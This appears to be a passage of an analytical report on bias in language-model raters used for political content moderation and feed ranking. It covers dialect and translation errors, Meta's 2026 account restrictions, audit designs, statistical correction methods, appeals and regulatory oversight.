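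In English, the fourth post means roughly, "Tomorrow we'll make a nuisance of ourselves at the courthouse until they count every vote." Translated word for word, it reads as a declaration of war and causes a false alarm. A rater that followed only the English half would flag nothing, even if the Spanish half contained a real threat. The results for Hindi in Latin letters suggest that missed threats may be a greater danger than false alarms when the mixture of languages is unfamiliar. Sabadin and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text, so the error rates are largely unknown.

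Large current models handle Spanish idioms well. Misreadings are more likely with cheap models and rarer languages, and on platforms that translate posts before rating them. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained about Meta's automatic translation. It had translated a comment calling Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner) as "future president". A rater that received only the translation would have scored the comment as a compliment.

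### Whether the scale fits other countries

Once someone explains the four posts, most people would agree on what each one meant, but people who understand a post can still disagree about whether it is anti-democratic.

The scale comes from research on supporters of the two main American parties, and seven of its eight definitions refer to parties or their supporters. For example, it defines support for partisan violence as willingness to use violent tactics against the other party's supporters. One of the survey questions behind the scale is about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump was lawfully elected.

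Such definitions work best where two parties compete and broadly accept the rules. With five parties, it isn't clear which one is "the other party". In some countries, several parties refuse to govern with one that they consider a danger to democracy. A post defending that refusal would probably use words that reduce trust in the excluded party. Under the codebook, these would count towards opposition to bipartisanship, though the post's author might reasonably see it as a defence of democracy.

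The scale fits speech about an undemocratic government worst. The prompt for undemocratic practices lists challenging the legitimacy of election results and attacking the independence of the judiciary, but includes no question about whether the election was honest or the court independent. Whether "They stole this election" is true depends on the country. The scale's definition covers only giving up democratic principles "for partisan gain", which arguably excludes exposing real fraud. But to apply that distinction, a rater has to know whether there was fraud, and a short post rarely contains the proof.

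A slogan against a government can sound like a call to kill. The Oversight Board's examples of wrongly removed speech include an Iranian protest slogan that literally wished death on the country's leader, but which protesters used to mean "down with" him. A rater working from a literal translation would probably judge that the slogan supports violence.

The problem can arise within the United States too. The courthouse post begins, "The judge threw out our ballots again," and a rater could treat this as an attack on the judiciary. If officials have often rejected a community's ballots, that community will write more posts like this than others do. A rater that applied the codebook perfectly would then lower more of that community's posts in the feed. The fault would lie in the codebook, so an audit that compared the rater with labellers who used the same codebook would not reveal it.

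Parts of the scale probably apply outside the United States, since a call to burn ballots is anti-democratic under any party system. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in other countries, and they ask researchers to involve marginalised communities in further work. But a platform that used the scale worldwide would be assuming that it fits countries where they did not test it.

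### Meta's restrictions on political accounts in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Meta restricted political accounts in the United States and Brazil during election campaigns, and blamed errors in its systems.

The No Kings coalition organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October, during a national day of action for early voting, its Instagram account went offline for about 90 minutes, and the coalition could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta apologised and gave two explanations, both reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). That day, Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone then wrote that a Claude tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the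 usual volume.

In Meta's second explanation, a language-model tool's reading set off the suspension. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that a security system mistook the tool's rapid requests for bot traffic. If Meta's account is right, the suspension had nothing to do with a model's rating of what the coalition wrote.

On 10 October, Lula's campaign accused Meta in Brazil's electoral court of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. Wallace recounts that a newspaper reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. The Oversight Board described part of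 the problem as excessive enforcement of fraud rules against Lula's advertising accounts. Lula won the runoff on 25 October.

It isn't clear whether a language model was involved in the restrictions on Lula in Brazil. The court had told Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and prosecutors said Meta had not fully complied. Meta does use AI to look for fraud in Brazil. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes a small newspaper there that lost its Facebook page in April after an AI system flagged three job listings as fraudulent. This doesn't establish that the system was a language model or that it had any part in the restrictions.

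In the third case, on 27 October, a week before the American midterms, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", a page run by the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that the campaign was posting from a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. The notice cited rules on "account integrity", and the page came back about an hour later. Two days later, Meta had still given no public reason, according to McMorris (2026), in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*. Wallace reports that by 3 November Meta had blamed its automation. It is unclear from that explanation whether a language model had judged the page.

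These cases show errors on political speech at moments when an hour offline was damaging, but they do not by themselves show bias against a group. All three accounts are on the left, and Legum lists further mistakes that affected Trump's critics, including Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Still, a list drawn from one side can't show how often Meta makes the same mistakes with the other, and Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Demonstrating bias would require comparing the rates of wrongful restrictions among similar accounts on both sides.

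Brazilian prosecutors came closest to making that comparison. They argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermines Meta's explanation that technical faults caused them. With only two candidates, though, differences in how the campaigns advertised could also have produced the pattern.

According to Wallace, Meta told the Financial Times that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Both figures are averages, so the models could still make more errors than human reviewers on one community's posts.

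The No Kings coalition and Nixon's campaign at least knew immediately that they had lost their accounts. The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about its protests and early voting "seemed suppressed" across Meta's platforms. Outsiders can't easily check whether posts were suppressed, and neither could the author of a downranked call to protest.

### Testing a rater by the author's community

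Jia and colleagues report GPT-4's errors for each attitude but not for each community of authors, and the field experiment on X relied on their validation. So neither study shows whether the failure Jia and colleagues warned about occurs.

An experiment could settle this for a particular rater and codebook. Researchers would recruit people from, say, six communities and ask them to share their own public political posts, so nobody had to guess an author's identity. Because few of those posts would be anti-democratic, participants would also point out public posts from their community that they considered anti-democratic, including some from disputed elections.

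Members of the community would first write a short note explaining any local reference, joke or quotation in the posts. Members and outsiders would then label every post with the same codebook. Posts the two groups agreed on would get a reference label. The researchers would report the others separately, because those disagreements are about the standard and can't count as errors by the rater.

The rater would then score each post in three forms: as written, with the explanatory note, and in a member's plain paraphrase. If the note corrected an error, the cause was probably missing local knowledge. If only the paraphrase corrected it, the wording was the more likely cause. An error that remained in all three forms would suggest a problem with how the rater interpreted the concept or applied the codebook.

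Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues suggest that if a rater gets 10% of posts wrong in most communities, about 200 posts from each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting one community where it gets 20% wrong. Detecting an error rate of 15% takes about 800 from each. Misses and false alarms need separate samples, so researchers studying six communities would need 2,400 posts to detect even the larger difference, and more if they wanted results for each attitude.

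The researchers would also have to avoid relying on the gap between the communities with the highest and lowest error rates, because chance alone can make it large. If the rater's true error rate were 10% for each of ten communities, and the researchers sampled 100 posts from each, that gap would average 9.2 percentage points.

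## What corrections achieve, and how language models compare with the alternatives

If such an experiment showed that a rater gets one town's posts wrong twice as often as everyone else's, the platform could respond in several ways, most of which require someone to first identify the bias or the group it affects. The harder test of a remedy is whether it also helps people affected by biases that nobody has noticed.

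### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the codebook, such as "Do not penalise dialect." Such an instruction covers only the biases its writer has thought of, and it may not correct even those. Party names kept affecting labels after Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their models to disregard them, and stating the dialect made the bias worse in Okpala and Cheng's test. A general instruction to be fair doesn't help much either, because a rater following it may still not know that "nobody leaves" can announce a sit-in.

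Evidence from social science suggests that changing a prompt's wording does little to prevent wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in wrong conclusions that the researchers could explain. This figure somewhat understates the value of a good prompt, because a good prompt can also make labels more accurate, and the researchers counted accuracy separately.

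A platform might reduce a bias it doesn't know about by changing the prompt so that the model rates each post alone instead of in a batch. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a standard English version that people had written to express the same intent. The platform would pay more for each rating, and the model would keep whatever associations it has with the dialect.

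### Asking several models

A platform could also ask several models and take the majority view, hoping that their mistakes differ. Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In two of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

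| Test | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single model | Shortfall compared with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

The panel did so little because the models tended to fail on the same items. If k models make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

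k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the first test φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a panel of a thousand would be worth less than 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong, so a platform can't treat a unanimous panel as proof.

These tests concern reasoning, so a panel might do better or worse at judging hostility. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same when models graded answers against written criteria. None of its panels reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of questions. On 82 of 83 questions that a cheaper kind of model got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

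A panel of models can dilute a bias that only one member has, even an unidentified one, but can do little about a bias that all its members share. All 19 models in Törnberg's experiment found more anger in African American English, and Törnberg concludes that switching models won't reliably remove such distortions. Better models may not solve this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

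### Separate cutoffs for each group

Suppose an auditor has established that the rater scores the courthouse town's posts 0.3 standard deviations too high. The platform can raise the town's cutoff by the same amount, from 1.28 to 1.58, which lowers the share of the town's posts it flags from 16.3% to 10%, the same as elsewhere. In a ranked feed, the platform would subtract 0.3 from the town's scores.

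This can correct the shift even when nobody knows which phrases cause it. But someone has to specify the group, and the platform has to know who belongs to it, which creates a risk of surveillance. Someone also has to measure the shift. If the platform instead flagged the same share of every community's posts, it would be assuming that hostile posts are equally common in all of them.

The platform may also have defined the group wrongly. Suppose a third of the town's posts are in a dialect that adds 0.9 to the score, while the rest have no shift. The average shift is still 0.3. After the correction, the platform flags 25% of the posts in dialect but only 6% of the others. The figure for the whole town is 12%, close enough to 10% that an auditor might well conclude the problem was solved.

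### Tests that communities help to build

People who use a dialect can name cues that an outside auditor would miss, so a test built with their help can reveal some unknown biases. Sabadin and colleagues describe two such projects. For Multilingual HateCheck, native speakers wrote contrasting hateful and harmless cases in ten languages. For AfriHate, native speakers who knew the regional culture labelled posts in fifteen African languages. Both teams consider local labelling necessary for measuring anything meaningful.

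CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, shows what such knowledge can add in its submission to the Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The submission describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with "6 million" and a juice-box emoji on the screen. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The meaning is clear in the video, but a rater that saw the same emoji in a text comment could easily take it for a drink.

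Members of a community are more likely to be aware of their slogans and jokes than of their habits of rhythm or punctuation, so they might not think to test whether a model has learned to associate one of those habits with hostility. Testing also doesn't correct bias by itself, and developers who tune the model until it passes may fix little beyond the phrases on the list, as Törnberg suspects they did with names.

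### Reviewing posts at random

A platform can look for errors without a theory of their cause by having people label a random sample of posts, with the model's scores hidden. The sample has to include posts the model didn't flag, because reviewers who see only flagged posts will never find the ones it should have flagged. It also has to include posts the model labeled with high confidence, because a model can misread a local idiom and still assign its label high confidence.

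This comes closest to a remedy for biases that nobody has identified, but it produces a list of errors, and someone still has to work out what the errors have in common. A small community contributes few of them, so reviewers could easily miss the pattern, especially if they came from outside that community and agreed with the rater about "nobody leaves".

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

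Researchers can use the same random sample to correct a figure that covers many posts, such as the share of the town's posts that are hostile. They don't need to know anything about the rater's biases to do so. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals from a model's predictions and a smaller set of real observations, whatever the model's faults. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the estimate in two parts:

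corrected average = average of the model's labels + average of (human label − model's label) in the sample.

Suppose the rater flags 1,300 of the town's 10,000 posts as hostile, or 13%. People then label 400 posts chosen at random. The rater flagged 52 of these, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 4 hostile ones. It therefore overcounted by 16 − 4 = 12 posts in 400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 13% − 3% = 10%. The margin of error is about 2.2 points either way, compared with 2.9 if the researchers had used only the 400 human labels.

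Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, apply the same idea to comparisons between groups of authors. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every post a value that researchers can use in an ordinary regression. A post that nobody labelled keeps its predicted label. A post that people did label gets

value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / π,

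where π is the probability that the post entered the sample, here 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. The full method trains a second model to predict the human label from the rater's label and other information, but the rater's own label will do for an example. A false alarm in the sample gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.04 = −24, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.04 = 25. Each error that people found thus stands in for 25 posts, and the average over all 10,000 is again (1,300 − 16×25 + 4×25) / 10,000 = 10%.

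The correction works for any kind of bias, as long as researchers know each post's chance of entering the sample and no post's chance is zero. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a model judged toxicity correctly only 56.6% of the time, and estimates of the share of toxic texts based on its labels were off by 34.8 percentage points on average. Correcting them with 100 human labels nearly eliminated that bias. But a single corrected estimate was still typically off by 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so a model this inaccurate added almost no information.

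A platform can't use either method to decide where to place a single post. A value of −24 is useful in an average but meaningless as a measure of one post's hostility. The 9,600 posts that nobody labelled probably include about 384 false alarms and 96 misses, and nobody knows which posts they are. Four posts from the town, scored on a scale of 0 to 4, show that subtracting the average error from every score doesn't help either.

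| Post | Rater's score | Human label | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident quotes a threat and rejects it | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| "Nobody leaves that courthouse until every vote is counted" | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "We're all going fishing again", a coded threat | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The rater's scores average 1.25 and the human labels average 0.75, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from each score. This corrects the average but leaves the order unchanged. The resident who rejected a threat still gets the largest penalty, and the coded threat still gets the same score as the recipe.

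Egami and colleagues say their method doesn't suit tasks that require a label for each document. They also warn that it can be sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. They note that it assumes all the documents are available when the sampling starts. That assumption can fail on a feed, where people might start using a new slogan the day after reviewers finish the sample.

The correction is still valuable to anyone who studies a feed, because uncorrected labels often lead to wrong conclusions. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models that Baumann and colleagues tested, and about half were wrong with the smallest. Random labels would have made 53% wrong. Missed differences were more common than false ones, so an auditor who compared communities using a model's labels could wrongly conclude that a feed treated them alike.

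Correction methods reduced false discoveries but increased missed effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. Researchers who had 1,000 human labels did best on average by using only those labels, and even then about 20% of their conclusions were wrong. Baumann and colleagues' best model was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the leading models, so the 31% is probably too high for current models, but the trade-off between false discoveries and missed effects would remain.

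### Appeals

An appeal can correct the decision on a single post even if the author doesn't know why the rater misjudged it, so appeals can fix errors caused by a bias that nobody has identified. But authors can appeal only the decisions they know about, and they seldom find out that a post has been downranked. Appeals also reveal only false alarms, because authors don't appeal when the rater misses a threat they posted.

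Some communities may appeal more often than others. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two towns, and 40 authors appeal in the first town but only 5 in the second. The platform then receives eight times as many appeals about its mistakes in the first town. If it trains its next model on the outcomes, the first town will benefit more. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so Meta may already face this problem.

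Who decides appeals also matters. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. A second model may well repeat the first one's mistake, for the same reason that panels fail. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, argue that humans should decide appeals promptly and that users should be able to supply context. The woman in the courthouse town could then explain that she meant a sit-in, which the rater could not have learned from any rewording of the codebook.

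### Compared with human reviewers

A flawed rater may still be better than what it replaces. In November 2026, Meta repeated to the Guardian its claim that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. It includes no error rate for the AI systems or for people, so a 13% fall could mean 87 mistakes per 1,000 decisions instead of 100, or 8.7 instead of 10. The statement also leaves out who decided what counted as a mistake.

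An average like this can hide a lot. Suppose human reviewers mislabel 10% of posts from every place, and the courthouse town writes 5% of all posts.

| Posts from | Human reviewers' error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Courthouse town | 10% | 20% |
| Everywhere else | 10% | 8.1% |
| All communities | 10% | 8.7% |

The platform could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes even though the town's residents faced twice as many as before. The opposite is just as possible. When Facebook had two reviewers for Sinhala, a model with a reasonable command of the language might have greatly reduced mistakes for Sri Lankans while barely changing the global average.

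Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that broke no rule. Some of the remaining human teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned they no longer existed. Meta denied enforcing its rules according to political affiliation and pointed out that users can appeal.

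Both accounts may be true. Employees who handle complaints see the failures and not the millions of correct decisions, and those whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to be critical. But they would be the first to notice if the systems were failing in particular languages, a problem that an average would not show. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each language, for both models and people.

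Human reviewers are less likely than models to make the same mistakes as one another. On the tests Kohli used, the human labellers together were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, and the models together to between 2.2 and 2.5. If many reviewers divide up a town's posts, some of them will understand "nobody leaves", whereas a single model rating all the posts is likely to make the same mistake every time.

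On the other hand, an auditor can run a thousand matched pairs through a model overnight, which is hardly possible with human reviewers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledges that automation also spares people from looking at horrific material for low pay.

Random review, human appeals and statistical correction all need people to label content, so a company that replaces its reviewers with an automated system also loses its means of checking that system.

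### Compared with older classifiers

The case for language models is stronger when the alternative is an older classifier. Sabadin and colleagues report that the original English version of HateCheck tested four such systems, two of them commercial. The systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts that used a reclaimed slur, and the commercial ones did worst. The systems handled friendly swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it. According to leaked Meta documents cited by York and McSherry, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the platform.

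Sabadin and colleagues' own test showed hardly any improvement in Arabic, so Arabic speakers have less reason than English speakers to welcome the change.

One advantage of older classifiers is that they stay the same until someone retrains them. Baumann and colleagues point out that each rewording of a language model's prompt in effect creates a new labeller. A platform that edits its codebook therefore can't rely on an audit done before the edit.

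### Compared with ranking by engagement

Feeds usually add a rating to predicted engagement, as MySky does, so the choice is between engagement alone and engagement plus a rating. Engagement ranking can also put a community at a disadvantage, since readers elsewhere may scroll past the town's posts because the phrasing is unfamiliar.

Suppose this lowers the town's engagement scores by 0.2 standard deviations. When 10% of other people's posts reach the top of the feed, 6.9% of the town's do. Now suppose the platform also penalizes posts based on a rating, and the penalties vary as much as the engagement scores but are unrelated to them. If the rating is unbiased, the share of the town's posts that reach the top rises to 7.7%, because engagement counts for less. If the rater penalizes the town's posts by 0.3 standard deviations too much, the share falls to 5.1%. In this example, the rating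 helps the town as long as the rater's bias stays below about 0.08 standard deviations.

Nobody seems to have measured both disadvantages for a real community, so we don't know which case is typical. But the example shows that a biased rating can be fairer than no rating, and that auditing the rater alone isn't enough to tell whether it is fairer. A chronological feed would avoid both disadvantages.

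### Who checks the platforms

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced an inquiry in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked for public comment on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in languages with little training data, when a case should go to a person, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board's early access to Meta's new system is confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check what it saw.

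The questions are about enforcement, and none mentions ranking. An earlier paper, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, called more broadly for continual testing of automated "moderation and curation systems" on the users most at risk, and curation would include feeds.

In July, York and McSherry set out eight recommendations on behalf of the EFF. They say companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, with particular attention to marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with few resources, and should disclose when and how they use automation. The EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour some kinds of expression. Its recommendation on appeals covers content that a platform has removed, but not posts it has downranked.

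The European Union's Digital Services Act covers some downranking. Article 17 requires platforms to give an author reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking their terms. Article 20 gives the author a right to complain and forbids fully automated decisions on the complaint. But the courthouse post breaks no rule, so if a platform uses the rating as one input to its ordinary ranking, the author probably has no right to an explanation.

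The Act sets further duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks that their ranking and moderation systems pose to elections, free expression and equal treatment, among other things, and pay for an independent audit. They must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Meta's 13% figure is not broken down by language, and even a separate figure for Spanish would average over all the communities that speak it.

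A company's risk assessment will mostly contain risks the company has thought of. Outsiders are more likely to find others, and Article 40 allows approved researchers to request a platform's internal data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. If researchers had the ratings of individual posts, they could recruit people from the courthouse town to label their neighbours' posts and see where those labels differed from the rater's, without having to guess the cause beforehand.
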